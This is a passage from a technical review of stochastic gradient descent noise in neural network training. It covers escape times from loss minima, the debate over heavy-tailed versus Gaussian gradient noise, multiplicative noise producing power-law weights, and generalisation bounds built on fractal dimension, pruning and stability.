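mean escape time = (2π/hₛ) · exp[(2bΔ/η) · (s/hₐ + (1 − s)/hₛ)]

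Here hₐ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape direction, hₛ is the size of the negative curvature at the saddle point on top of the barrier, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The formula uses the noise strength at the minimum for a share s of the climb and the strength at the saddle for the rest. Some approximation of this kind is necessary because the curvature changes sign on the way up. If the noise followed the curvature exactly, it would vanish where the sign changes, and the weights could never cross the barrier.

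For example, take two basins on either side of the same saddle, both with a barrier of height 0.01. The sharp one has a curvature of 2 and the flat one a curvature of 1. Let η = 0.1, b = 100, hₛ = 2 and s = 0.5. The exponent is 10 for the sharp basin and 15 for the flat one, so the weights stay in the flat basin e⁵, or 148, times as long. The table compares this with the other noise models, treating both basins as parabolas when calculating their widths for the Lévy model:

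| Noise | Time in flat basin / time in sharp basin, b = 100 | Same ratio, b = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, equal in all directions | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian, following the curvature | 148 | 22,000 |
| Lévy, α = 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Larger batches strengthen the preference for the flat basin, but they also make escape extremely slow. In the example, leaving the sharp basin takes about 690,000 steps at b = 100 and 15 billion at b = 200. As with heavy tails, escape takes longer under the noise that favours the flat basin more strongly. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama conclude that large-batch training gets stuck near sharp minima because no realistic run is long enough to leave them, which reconciles the stronger preference with the small-batch observation.

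The theory also predicts that SGD favours wide minima. In a parabolic basin with half-width a, the barrier height is Δ = ha²/2. If the noise keeps the strength it has at the minimum, the exponent 2bΔ/(ηh) becomes ba²/η. Depth and curvature cancel, so the half-width is the only property of the basin left in the exponent. This happens because the stronger noise in a steep direction exactly offsets the stronger pull back to the minimum, so the weights spread equally far in steep and shallow directions. Gaussian noise can therefore select minima by width without the jumps that Şimşekli and colleagues thought were necessary.

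The rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues applies here too, because a rescaling that brings the edge of the basin ten times closer in one direction divides this exponent by 100.

### Assumptions and tests

The formula requires the loss to be approximately quadratic near the minimum and the saddle, and the weights to settle into a steady distribution inside the basin before they escape. It also requires weak noise, with Δ/D above 6 as a rule of thumb. At a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 128, the barrier height must therefore be more than 0.00023 times the curvature. The formula also assumes that one path over one saddle dominates, although the rates for several separate paths can be added.

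Xie, Sato and Sugiyama first tested the predictions on a ten-dimensional function with known minima and barriers. They then pretrained small networks, with one hidden layer of ten units, on four public datasets. They counted a run as an escape when any weight moved more than 0.05 from its starting value, and repeated each setting 100 times. They varied the sharpness by multiplying every weight by √k inside the loss function, which multiplies the curvature by k. The logarithm of the escape time was close to linear in 1/k, in the batch size and in 1/η, as the formula predicts.

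The batch-size result is hard to reconcile with α-stable noise. Under that model, the escape time grows only as b^(α−1), where b is the batch size, so doubling b at α = 1.2 lengthens the escape time by about 15%.

The sharpness result is less informative because the rescaling that multiplies the curvature by k also divides the basin's squared width by k. The experiment therefore cannot separate a preference for flatness from a preference for width. The limit of 0.05, which was rescaled along with the basin, was also arbitrary, and the researchers did not know which minima lay inside it.

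The sweeps over sharpness and step size on the four public datasets used a batch size of 1. The researchers suggest that batches this small may need a heavy-tailed theory. The exponential law still fitted, which is evidence against power-law jumps in these networks. It does not show that the noise was Gaussian, because other noise with sufficiently light tails also gives exponential escape times.

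### Where the covariance relation fails

The main evidence against the relation comes from *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, a later paper with the same first author. Xie and colleagues point out that the earlier comparison covered the small eigenvalues but missed the largest ones. They computed the top few thousand eigenvalues of both matrices for LeNet and a fully connected network on MNIST. Corresponding eigenvalues sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten, both near minima and far from them.

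This is a serious problem for the escape formula, because escape happens mainly along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. If the noise covariance is c times H/b, the exponent is divided by c. With c = 10, the ratio in the example falls from 148 to 1.6, and the noise is no longer weak enough for the formula to apply. With c = 0.1, the ratio is about 5 × 10²¹. The theory therefore can't give reliable escape times for a minimum unless someone measures the noise there.

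Some of the theory still holds. The largest eigenvalues of the covariance did fall in inverse proportion to batch size, and in trained networks the two sets of eigenvalues declined at similar rates from the largest to the smallest. Noise is still much stronger in some directions than in others. But a preference for flat minima also requires c to be similar at different minima, which comparing the two matrices at one minimum cannot show.

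The eigenvalues of the noise covariance also help to explain the power laws across coordinates. The k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to k^(−q), and Xie and colleagues measured q between 1.26 and 1.43 for LeNet. If the noise along each eigenvector is Gaussian, its typical size along the k-th is proportional to k^(−q/2), so the number of eigenvectors with typical noise larger than x is proportional to x^(−2/q). Pooling the noise from all the eigenvectors then gives a power law with a tail index of 2/q, up to a cut-off set by the largest eigenvalue. The index is about 1.4 to 1.6 for LeNet and 2.3 for the fully connected network, where q was about 0.87.

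Individual weights are mixtures of these directions, so the calculation does not exactly predict measurements across weights. But it shows that a smooth range of noise strengths can produce a power law without a separate group of very noisy weights. The eigenvalues also followed a power law when Xie and colleagues trained LeNet on completely random labels, from which a network can learn nothing that generalises, so a power law across coordinates is not in itself a sign of good generalisation.

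### Noise that grows with the loss

Setting the covariance to H/b also gives the wrong answer for a squared loss at a perfect fit. The noise then vanishes, but the Hessian usually does not. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived a relation that avoids this. With a squared loss, the gradient on one example is its error times the gradient of the network's output, so gᵢgᵢᵀ is twice the example's loss times a matrix that depends only on the output gradient. If the losses are uncorrelated with these matrices, one can average the two separately. Near a minimum the average matrix is about H, so

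noise covariance ≈ 2f(w)H/b

This equals H/b only when the average squared error is 1. As the weights climb out of a basin, the loss rises and the noise gets stronger. Mori and colleagues handle this by changing the clock so that time runs faster where the loss is high. On the new clock the noise has constant strength, and the weights move down the slope of log f instead of f. The height of the barrier in log f then determines the escape rate:

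escape rate ≈ (√(hₐhₛ)/2π) · (loss at saddle / loss at minimum)^−(b/(ηhₐ) + 1 − n/2)

Here n is the number of directions with substantial curvature. Suppose b/(ηhₐ) is 10 and n is 2, so the exponent is −10. A barrier that rises from a loss of 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the escape time by 1,024. One that rises from 0.10 to 0.11 has the same height but multiplies the escape time by only 2.6. The escape time therefore still depends on the depth of the minimum, but through the ratio of the losses rather than their difference.

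The formula gives a power law without heavy-tailed noise, but a different one from the Lévy theory's. It is a power of the loss ratio with b/η in the exponent, so the escape time still grows exponentially with the batch size and with 1/η. Sharp minima are less stable because a larger hₐ makes the exponent smaller. Minima with many steep directions are also less stable, and the theory predicts that no minimum is stable once n exceeds 2(b/(ηhₐ) + 1). SGD can never leave a minimum with zero loss, so in a network that can fit its training data perfectly, any selection between minima would have to happen before the network reaches that fit.

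Mori and colleagues tested the assumptions as well as the result. In a network that classified 10,000 MNIST digits as odd or even, averaging the two factors separately gave nearly the right eigenvalues, except for the very smallest, throughout training. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the total noise variance was roughly proportional to the loss late in training but not early.

To test the escape rate, they pretrained a network with ten hidden units on the same digit task until its loss settled at about 0.035. They then measured how long SGD took to push the loss above various multiples of its starting value. The times followed power laws with exponents close to those predicted. They took hₐ from the largest Hessian eigenvalue, 95.6, but could tell from the spectrum only that n was about 10, and chose n = 9 because it fitted. Reaching a given loss is also not the same as crossing a barrier.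 They ran the same kind of test on linear regression, which has only one minimum and so no barrier to cross.

Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. The curvature measured on a minibatch varies from batch to batch, which adds noise in proportion to the squared distance from the minimum. The total noise variance around minima of a plain convolutional network and ResNet18 did follow a quadratic curve. In one dimension, the resulting escape time is proportional to

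(1 + 2Δ/(κησ_g))^(κ − 1/2), with κ = hₐ/(ησ_H)

where σ_g is the variance of the noise at the minimum and σ_H is the variance of the minibatch curvature. The escape time is a power of the barrier height instead of an exponential. In a two-dimensional simulation, noise of this kind could match how often SGD escaped within 500 steps, while constant Gaussian noise could not.

Meng and colleagues also conclude that SGD leaves sharp minima faster than flat ones. The formula supports this if κ is the same at both minima, because the factor in front is proportional to 1/√hₐ. But if σ_g and σ_H are the same, doubling the curvature doubles κ and can reverse the result. With 2Δ/(ησ_g) = 20 and κ rising from 2 to 4, for example, the full formula implies that the weights stay in the sharper minimum about nine times as long as in the flatter one. Noise that depends on the weights therefore favours flat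 minima only if it also increases with curvature from one minimum to another.

### A direct comparison of escape times

Battash and Lindenbaum compared the Lévy and Gaussian theories in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They trained a three-layer network on three small datasets, BreastW, Cardio and Satellite, with batches of 256. They treated the weights as a minimum once the loss on the full dataset had barely changed for more than 100 steps. They then reduced the batch size to 32 and counted the steps until the loss had risen by a preset amount, averaging over 100 runs at each of several step sizes. To these averages they fitted their own Lévy model, which has a separate tail index for each weight, and the Gaussian formula of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama. Both had the same number of free parameters.

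The Lévy model fitted better on all three datasets at batch size 32. At batch size 8, it fitted better on BreastW and about equally well on Cardio, but predicted escape times that were too long on Satellite. The 2024 version acknowledges this limitation with small batches. This result is awkward for the theory because gradient noise is least Gaussian when batches are small, so a model based on jumps should have its clearest advantage there.

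As the step size η shrinks, escape time grows as a power of 1/η in the Lévy model, but exponentially in 1/η in the Gaussian formula. The two curves can look very similar over a limited range of step sizes. For example, exp(0.04/η) falls from 55 to 7.4 as η goes from 0.01 to 0.02, and a power law through the same two points stays within about 19% of it over that range. Escape times are roughly exponentially distributed, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 10%. Telling the curves apart would therefore require a wide range of step sizes.

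Gaussian noise can also produce a power law, so even a clearly better fit for the power law would not establish heavy tails. The exponential formula applies only when escape is rare. If the preset rise in loss is small compared with the ordinary fluctuations, the weights can reach it by a random walk before the gradient pulls them back. Each step adds a displacement with variance proportional to η², so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η².

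The test also cannot show whether escape depends on width or depth. Battash and Lindenbaum used a rise in loss as their criterion for escape because they did not know where the basins ended, but the loss can rise that far without the weights leaving the basin. The choice of criterion may partly explain why their results differ from those of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, who found exponential scaling on a dataset that seems closely related to Cardio. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama used distance from the starting point, a different network and a batch size of 1.

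Two further experiments in the same paper do not distinguish between the theories. In one, the probability that a run had not yet escaped fell exponentially with time over 1,000 runs. Both theories predict this, because in both, escape is a rare event that can happen at any moment. In the other, the researchers added α-stable noise to gradient descent on a two-dimensional function. The process usually escaped along the axis with the smaller α, doing so about 82% of the time with indices of 0.55 and 1.05. This supports their mathematics but does not show that SGD noise is heavy-tailed, because they added the heavy-tailed noise themselves.

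A stronger test would measure the noise first, so that no parameters needed fitting. Starting from the same trained weights, one could compare the escape times of ordinary SGD with those under Gaussian noise whose covariance matched the real noise at every step. If the times agreed, escape in that network would not depend on heavy tails, but if SGD escaped much faster, the covariance alone could not explain the escape times.

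## How can the weights become heavy-tailed when the data are not?

SGD noise gets stronger as the weights move away from a minimum. Mori and colleagues used this to derive power-law escape times from noise without heavy tails. The same property can give the weights themselves power-law tails, even if the noise at any fixed weights is light-tailed. Two papers showed this within days of each other in June 2020, one by Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues and the other, *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization*, by Hodgkinson and Mahoney. They moved attention from the tails of the noise to the tails of the weights.

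### Multiplying by random factors

Near a minimum w*, the gradient on a single example changes roughly in proportion to the distance from the minimum. Write x = w − w* for the displacement and Hᵢ for the Hessian of the loss on example i. The SGD update then becomes a random linear recursion:

xₖ = Mₖxₖ₋₁ + qₖ, with Mₖ = I − (η/b) · (sum of Hᵢ over minibatch k)

The term qₖ is −η times the minibatch's average gradient at the minimum. It adds ordinary noise and keeps the weights from settling at x = 0. The factor Mₖ is random because the curvature differs between examples. Most minibatches shrink the displacement, but one with unusually high curvature makes SGD overshoot the minimum so far that the weights end up further from it than they started. When several such minibatches occur in a row, each one multiplies the displacement again. Researchers call the randomness in Mₖ multiplicative noise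 and the randomness in qₖ additive noise.

Harry Kesten proved in 1973 that recursions of this kind can have power-law tails, and Charles Goldie developed a more general approach in 1991. A short consistency argument gives the tail index for a single weight. Suppose that after long training P(|x| > t) is about c·t^(−α) for large t. Far from the minimum q is negligible, so one more step multiplies x by M:

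P(|Mx| > t) ≈ E[c · (t/|M|)^(−α)] = E[|M|^α] · c·t^(−α)

If the distribution has settled, another step must leave it unchanged, so α has to satisfy E[|M|^α] = 1.

Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025), in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, set out the main conditions for heavy-tailed weights, none of which requires M or q to be heavy-tailed. For one weight, the average of log|M| must be negative, so that displacements shrink in the long run, but |M| must sometimes exceed 1. There must also be no point that every minibatch leaves unchanged.

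### An example with one weight

Consider linear regression with one weight. The input a has a standard Gaussian distribution, the target y is an independent standard Gaussian, and every step uses fresh data. The best weight is 0, the curvature is 1, and the random factor is

M = 1 − η · (a₁² + … + a_b²)/b

Each a² has mean 1 and variance 2, so the square of the batch average has mean 1 + 2/b. This gives

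E[M²] = 1 − 2η + η²(1 + 2/b)

The variance of the weight stays finite in the long run only if E[M²] is below 1, which means a step size below 2b/(b + 2). This limit is 0.67 for b = 1 and 1.6 for b = 8. Solving E[|M|^α] = 1 for other values of α gives the step sizes at which the tails reach a given heaviness:

| Batch size | α = 4 | α = 2 (variance becomes infinite) | α = 1 (mean becomes undefined) | No settled distribution beyond |
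|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 1.60 | 1.92 | 2.49 |

For example, at b = 1 and η = 0.8, the geometric mean of |M| is about 0.63, so a typical step shrinks the displacement by more than a third. But about 11% of steps increase it, E[M²] is 1.32, and the tail index is about 1.5. If the weight starts at 0, its variance after k steps is 2(1.32^k − 1), which is about 30 after 10 steps and 2 million after 50. Most runs stay within a few units of zero throughout, and very rare excursions account for nearly all of this variance.

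At any fixed weight x, the gradient noise has finite variance, (2x² + 1)/b, and its tails fall roughly exponentially. With a large enough batch, it is close to Gaussian at any given x. Finding nearly Gaussian noise across minibatches is therefore strong evidence against the 2019 model, in which the noise itself jumps, but it does not rule out heavy-tailed weights.

### Many weights

With many weights M is a matrix, and products of random matrices depend on the order of multiplication and on direction. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replace E[|M|^s] with the long-run growth rate

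h(s) = limit of (E‖MₖMₖ₋₁…M₁‖^s)^(1/k) as k grows

where ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. If displacements shrink in the long run and h(α) = 1 for some positive α, the weights settle into a distribution with tail index α. For independent Gaussian inputs of variance σ², h(s) reduces to the average of |Me|^s for any fixed vector e of length 1, so α no longer requires a limit of matrix products.

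In this Gaussian case the curvature is σ² in every direction. The researchers proved that tails get heavier with more weights. They also get heavier with a larger step size, a smaller batch or higher curvature, as long as α is at least 1. With d weights, the variance becomes infinite at

η = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1))

With 100 weights, σ = 1 and b = 1, the critical step size is only 0.0196. The noise scale η/b is a good guide to the tails when the number of weights d is much larger than b, because its critical value then hardly depends on the batch size. With one weight, the critical value of η/b falls from 0.67 at b = 1 to 0.2 at b = 8, so η/b alone does not determine the tail index. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) likewise explains why scaling the step size in proportion to the batch size fails at large step sizes or small batches.

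*Analysing heavy-tail properties of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Damek and Mentemeier, 2024) identifies gaps in the original proofs. One theorem assumed that M has a probability density over all matrices, which is impossible because M is always symmetric. The paper recovers the main results by another method and extends them beyond Gaussian inputs.

Simulations are consistent with this mechanism. In regressions with 100 weights, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues estimated the tail index without pooling the weights. The estimates fell as η/b rose, sometimes to below 1. When they replaced SGD with RMSProp, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, most estimates were around 2. The mechanism therefore may not carry over to networks trained with adaptive methods such as Adam.

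### Multiplicative noise in general

Hodgkinson and Mahoney asked how far the result depends on linear regression. They treated any optimiser as a random map that takes the current weights to the next ones. Let K be the most this map stretches any distance, and k the least it stretches distances far from the minimum. If log K is negative on average and k exceeds 1 with positive probability, the tail of the distribution the weights settle into lies between two power laws, whose exponents α and β satisfy E[k^α] = 1 and E[K^β] = 1.

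This covers nonlinear models in principle, but the conditions are hard to meet. For k to exceed 1, a single minibatch must push the weights further away in every direction. In linear regression, a minibatch with fewer examples than there are weights leaves some directions untouched, so k is at most 1. For the same reason, K is at least 1, so log K cannot be negative on average. Weight decay can make the condition on K hold, but a constant amount of it does not make k exceed 1. In *Approximate Heavy Tails in Offline (Multi-Pass) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Lehman Pavasovic, Durmus and Şimşekli say they know of no popular non-convex problem that meets all the conditions. Their example of a problem that does is logistic regression with a randomly varying penalty on the weights.

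Hodgkinson and Mahoney also ran experiments that do not depend on the theorem. On a one-dimensional function with many basins, both heavy-tailed additive noise and Gaussian multiplicative noise let the weight jump between basins. The weight stayed close to the minima with multiplicative noise but spread out around them with additive noise. They then trained a small network using SGD with a batch size of 1 and compared it with full gradient descent plus Gaussian noise, whose covariance approximately matched that of SGD on average. Only SGD frequently jumped between what looked like basins. This suggests that the average covariance misses something important, but it doesn't establish whether the missing part is the dependence on the weights or the non-Gaussian shape of single-example noise. The only evidence for these jumps is also a three-dimensional plot of the path.

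### Reusing a finite dataset

The regression theory assumes that every draw gives a fresh example, while real training reuses a fixed set. A finite training set bounds the gradient noise at any given weights, but it doesn't necessarily bound the weights.

In the one-weight example with b = 1, a dataset of n inputs gives n possible values of the factor M, 1 − ηaᵢ². If the largest aᵢ² is below 2/η, multiplying by M never increases the displacement, and the weight stays in a bounded region. If the largest aᵢ² is above 2/η and displacements still shrink on average, the weight generally has an exact power-law tail. The tail index is the positive α for which the average of |1 − ηaᵢ²|^α over the dataset equals 1. Among 1,000 Gaussian inputs the largest square is typically about 11.5, so the change from a bounded weight to a power-law tail comes at a step size of about 0.17.

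This helps reconcile claims that seem to conflict. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues say that finite data can keep all moments bounded, so one cannot expect exact power laws in general. Hodgkinson and Mahoney say that power laws can arise even from data with finite support, and the results of Damek and Mentemeier cover such data. Which case applies depends on whether any minibatch is sharp enough, at the given step size, to push the weights outwards.

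Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues proved a result that covers both cases. If SGD on fresh data has a tail index α above 1, then SGD on n reused examples has, with high probability,

P(‖x‖ > t) ≈ c/t^α, up to constant factors and an error of order 1/(t√n)

The error shrinks as the dataset grows. But for a fixed dataset size n, it falls only as 1/t, more slowly than the power law, so it dominates at large t. Ignoring constants, the theorem guarantees a power law only up to t = n^(1/(2(α−1))). With 50,000 examples, this limit is 50,000 for α = 1.5 but only about 15 for α = 3.

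The proof also requires log‖M‖ to be negative on average, which is impossible if the batch has fewer examples than there are weights. The simulations with 100 weights and batches of up to 20 are therefore outside the theorem's scope, although the estimated index approached the fresh-data value as n grew. The researchers also trained networks on 25%, 50% and 75% of the data, and the estimates correlated strongly with those from the full set. Because they again pooled the weights within each layer, the correlation shows that the estimates are stable, but not that the tails follow a power law.

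### Power laws from Brownian motion

Jiao and Keller-Ressel, in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024), obtained explicit bounds on the tail index from a continuous-time model. Its noise is Brownian, with the covariance that Mori and colleagues derived, 2f(w)H/b. The noise is Gaussian at any given weights but gets stronger as the loss rises. For linear regression without weight decay, with curvatures h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … in different directions, the bounds are

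1 + 2b/(ηh₁) − (h₂ + h₃ + …)/h₁ ≤ α ≤ 1 + 2b/(ηh₁)

where the lower bound requires a small enough step size. Both bounds fall with a larger step size and rise with a larger batch, as in the discrete theory. The bounds are close together if one direction is much steeper than all the others combined, and far apart if many directions are similarly steep.

The model matches SGD much better with many weights than with one. For Gaussian data with 100 weights, equal curvature of 1 and b = 1, the variance becomes infinite at a step size of 0.0200 in the model and 0.0196 in SGD. With one weight, these step sizes are 2 and 0.67. The covariance formula assumes that an example's loss is unrelated to its curvature, but with one weight a large input raises both. When there are many weights and examples, the existing guarantee that the model tracks SGD covers quantities such as the loss over a fixed time,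 but not the tails after indefinitely long training.

Jiao and Keller-Ressel also trained regression models and three-layer networks 1,000 times per setting, and looked at the final weights along a single direction. In all six settings, these weights passed a goodness-of-fit test for a Student-t distribution, whose power-law tails can have any index, and failed one for an α-stable distribution. Both distributions were fitted to the same data used in the tests, which makes the tests too easy to pass but the failures more convincing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, who proved an α-stable limit only for long averages of the iterates, not for the final weights.

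Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues argued that a Lévy-driven equation describes SGD better than Brownian models when α is below 2. The homogenised model weakens this argument, because a Brownian equation can also produce a tail index below 2 if the noise depends on the weights. *Power-law Dynamic arising from machine learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with noise whose covariance grows quadratically around a minimum. So a power law in the weights is not evidence that a model of SGD needs jumps.

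Hodgkinson and Mahoney expected stronger weight decay to make the tails heavier, but the bounds of Jiao and Keller-Ressel imply that it makes them lighter. Either can happen in the one-weight example. A small penalty λ changes the factor M to 1 − ηλ − η · (average of a²), which lowers E[M²] if η is below 1 and raises it if η is above 1. At the step size where the variance becomes infinite, a little weight decay makes the tails lighter for b = 1 but heavier for b = 8.

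### Exit times without jumps in the noise

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues suggested that SGD leaves sharp minima more easily because higher curvature lowers α. They based this on the earlier exit-time results, which assume heavy-tailed noise, although the noise at fixed weights in their own model has finite variance. Rhee and colleagues later filled this gap for the linear recursion by proving that the mean time to leave a ball of radius R around the minimum grows roughly as R^α if displacements shrink in the long run, and as log R if they grow.

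The exit time is a power of the distance, as with Lévy noise, but the weights escape through repeated expanding steps instead of one jump. In the one-weight example with b = 1, increasing the curvature by about 74% can lower α from 4 to 2. Ignoring constants, the time to move a distance of 10 then falls from about 10,000 steps to about 100. Multiplicative noise can therefore favour both flat and wide minima. However, this result applies to very large R at a fixed step size, while the Lévy exit law applies to very small noise in a basin of fixed size. The recursion also describes a single parabola, which has no edge or neighbouring basin.

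### Does this carry over to deep networks?

One reason to think so is the "edge of stability". Rhee and colleagues describe experiments in which full gradient descent moves towards sharper regions until the largest curvature is about 2/η, then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling. In the one-weight example, the variance becomes infinite at a curvature of 0.67/η for b = 1 and 1.6/η for b = 8, both below 2/η. If small-batch training comes anywhere near the same threshold, steps that push the weights outwards should be common in the directions of highest curvature.

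Training may be long enough for heavy tails to develop in those directions. Damek and Mentemeier proved that after any fixed number of steps the tails are lighter than in the settled distribution, so an exact power law never appears in a finite run. But the distribution can approximate a power law over a wide range quite quickly. In the example with η = 0.8 and b = 1, an excursion to a distance of 1,000 typically takes only about 16 steps to build up. Flat directions take longer. If the curvature is h, the influence of the starting weights lasts for around 1/(ηh) steps, and deep networks have many directions in which h is close to zero.

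A more basic difficulty is that the recursion comes from a quadratic approximation, which Damek and Mentemeier note is generally valid only near the minimum. The tail index describes how the weights behave far from the minimum. In a real network, the curvature may change or the weights may enter another basin long before an excursion is large enough to show a power law. In that case, the theory doesn't explain how large excursions become, though it can still explain why they begin.

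If a network fits its training data perfectly, there is no minibatch noise at the minimum, so q is always zero, which violates one of Kesten's conditions. If displacements shrink in the long run, SGD converges to the minimum and the settled distribution has no spread. Heavy-tailed excursions could still occur before it converges, but a theory of the settled distribution does not describe them.

Reducing the step size η has a similar effect. In the regression theory, α rises without limit as η goes to zero, so the random movement around a minimum has very light tails by the end of a typical schedule. Any lasting effect of heavy tails would have to come from where the weights went earlier in training.

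Direct evidence from networks is limited. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues found that as η/b rose, the estimated index fell in every layer of fully connected networks and in most layers of a convolutional one. This matches the prediction, but they pooled the weights within each layer, so a higher η/b could have lowered the estimates just by making those weights more unequal in size.

Later extensions mostly leave this gap open. *Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in Decentralized SGD* (2022) studies training in which several computers exchange their weights, and finds heavier tails than in ordinary SGD in every case it tests. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives an α-stable limit for averages of the iterates in nonlinear problems, and *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients* (2026) gives the tail of the last iterate. Both 2026 papers assume power-law tails instead of deriving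 them from light-tailed data.

The source of heavy tails may also differ between kinds of model. Wang and Rhee list imbalanced training data as a separate mechanism from multiplicative noise. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the α-stable account as still under debate and gives multiplicative noise as one alternative. For language models, the review cites work that attributes heavy-tailed gradients to Zipf's law, the roughly inverse relation between a word's frequency and its rank. On that account, the heavy tails originate in the text rather than in SGD.

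## Do generalisation bounds show that heavier tails help?

The wide-minimum argument links heavy tails to generalisation only indirectly. Since 2020, researchers have tried to prove a direct link using generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on the generalisation gap. Some of these bounds shrink as the tail index α falls, but others grow, or switch between shrinking and growing at a threshold. None shows that heavier tails improve generalisation in a real deep network.

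Standard bounds on the gap between training and test error grow roughly as √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, so these bounds allow a gap of more than 100% and are uninformative. Heavy tails were appealing partly because they might allow bounds that replace d with something much smaller.

### The dimension of the training path

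*Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues, 2020) bounded the largest generalisation gap along the training path in terms of the path's fractal dimension. The dimension describes how fast the number of balls needed to cover a set grows as the balls shrink. A line segment takes about 1/r balls of radius r, and a filled square takes about 1/r². A fractal of dimension D takes about r^(−D), where D need not be a whole number.

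The Hausdorff dimension makes this precise and allows pieces of different sizes. For a given s, we cover the set with small pieces, chosen to make the sum of the s-th powers of their diameters as small as possible. The dimension is the value of s below which this sum tends to infinity, and above which it tends to zero, as the maximum allowed diameter shrinks to zero.

An α-stable process typically moves about t^(1/α) in time t, so it takes about r^α to leave a ball of radius r. Covering the path it traces in one unit of time therefore takes about r^(−α) balls, so the path has dimension α if there are at least two weights. With r = 0.001, that is about a million balls at α = 2 but only about 4,000 at α = 1.2, because the heavier-tailed path jumps over much of the space.

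Fewer balls give a smaller bound. For one fixed weight vector, the probability of a large gap falls exponentially with n. For N vectors, the probability that any of them has a large gap is at most N times as high, so the bound depends on ln N. Checking one vector per ball is enough if the loss changes little within a ball. With probability at least 1 − γ, and for large enough n, the result is

largest gap on the path ≤ B √[(2D ln(nL²) + ln(1/γ)) / n]

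where the loss lies between 0 and B, and L limits how fast it changes with the weights. The dimension D takes the place of the number of weights.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

1. A Feller process approximates SGD. This is a continuous-time process that behaves locally like a Lévy process, with noise that can depend on the current weights.
2. The path is regular enough for its Hausdorff dimension to determine how many equal-sized balls cover it.
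3. The path does not depend too strongly on the training data.

The last assumption is the most troublesome, because training is meant to make the weights depend on the data. One version of the theorem measures this dependence by a constant M and replaces ln(1/γ) with ln(4M/γ). If the dependence is strong, M can grow exponentially with n, and this part of the bound does not shrink with more data. Another version avoids M by covering the paths for all possible training sets together, but it requires the union of those paths to be regular too. Şimşekli and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on M is hard to verify and that nobody knows in advance how large n must be.

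The link between dimension and tails also does not hold for every process. Dimension depends on the smallest jumps, while the tail index describes the largest. An α-stable process has the same exponent for both, but in other processes the exponents can differ. Deleting every jump above some length from an α-stable process makes all its moments finite but leaves its dimension at α. Adding rare power-law jumps to Brownian motion can make the variance infinite, while the dimension stays at 2.

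If the noise has a different index in each layer, the largest index sets the bound, so one layer with Gaussian noise removes the benefit of heavier tails in the others. In the exit-time result, by contrast, the smallest index dominates.

SGD visits only finitely many points, and a finite set has dimension 0. Joining the points with straight lines gives a path of dimension 1, however heavy the tails are. The dimension equals α only in the continuous approximation, although *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* credits later work with extending the results to discrete steps.

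### Heavy-tailed weights are easier to prune

*Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Barsbey, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a link that depends on the tails of the weights instead of the noise. If a few very large weights account for most of the length of the weight vector, setting the others to zero (pruning) changes the vector little. A network that needs fewer non-zero weights takes less information to describe, which gives a smaller bound.

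The table shows how much of a vector's squared length its largest 10% of entries hold. For the power laws, P(|w| > x) = x^(−α) for x above 1. The shares vary between samples when α is below 2, so these are typical values:

| Distribution of the weights | 1,000 weights | 1,000,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 44% | 44% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 44% | 46% |
| Power law, α = 1.9 | 78% | 90% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 93% | 99% |

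Pruning the smallest 90% of a million Gaussian weights changes the weight vector by about 75% of its length. For weights with tail index α = 1.5, the change is about 8%. If α is below 2, the largest entries' share of the vector's length tends to 100% as the network grows. Barsbey and colleagues used this to prove that, in a large enough network, one can prune any fixed fraction of the weights with arbitrarily small error.

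They assume that, as the network and the training time both grow, the weights become independent and each layer's weights converge to a single heavy-tailed distribution. Other researchers had already proved independence for networks with one hidden layer, but the weights there have finite variance. The proofs of heavy tails cover simpler problems such as linear regression. Nobody had shown that both properties hold together in a deep network. The pruning theorems do, however, allow some dependence between weights.

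The resulting bound on the pruned network's test error grows roughly as √κ, where κ is the fraction of weights kept. The tail index affects the bound only through κ. The researchers proved only part of the claim that heavier tails allow a smaller κ at a given pruning error, and left a fuller theory for later. A more explicit version assumes α-stable weights that shrink so fast as the network grows that the length of the whole weight vector falls roughly as 1/√d.

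### Changing one training example

Algorithmic stability gives another way to bound the generalisation gap. Suppose we train a network, replace a single training example and train again. If the expected loss on any test point changes by at most ε, the expected generalisation gap is also at most ε. The effect of heavy tails on this bound depends on whether they make the trained weights more or less sensitive to one example.

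*Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* answers this question for linear regression with α-stable noise. With a single weight θ, the distribution of θ after long training is α-stable with scale (1/(αs))^(1/α), where s is the average squared input. Its variance is infinite, so the expected squared error is infinite on any dataset and SGD cannot be stable under that loss. The paper therefore keeps the squared loss for training but measures stability with a surrogate loss, |θx|^p with 1 ≤ p < α, which has a finite expectation.

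For p = 1, the stability bound is proportional to

(1/(αs)) · Γ(1 − 1/α) · (1/(αs))^(1/α)
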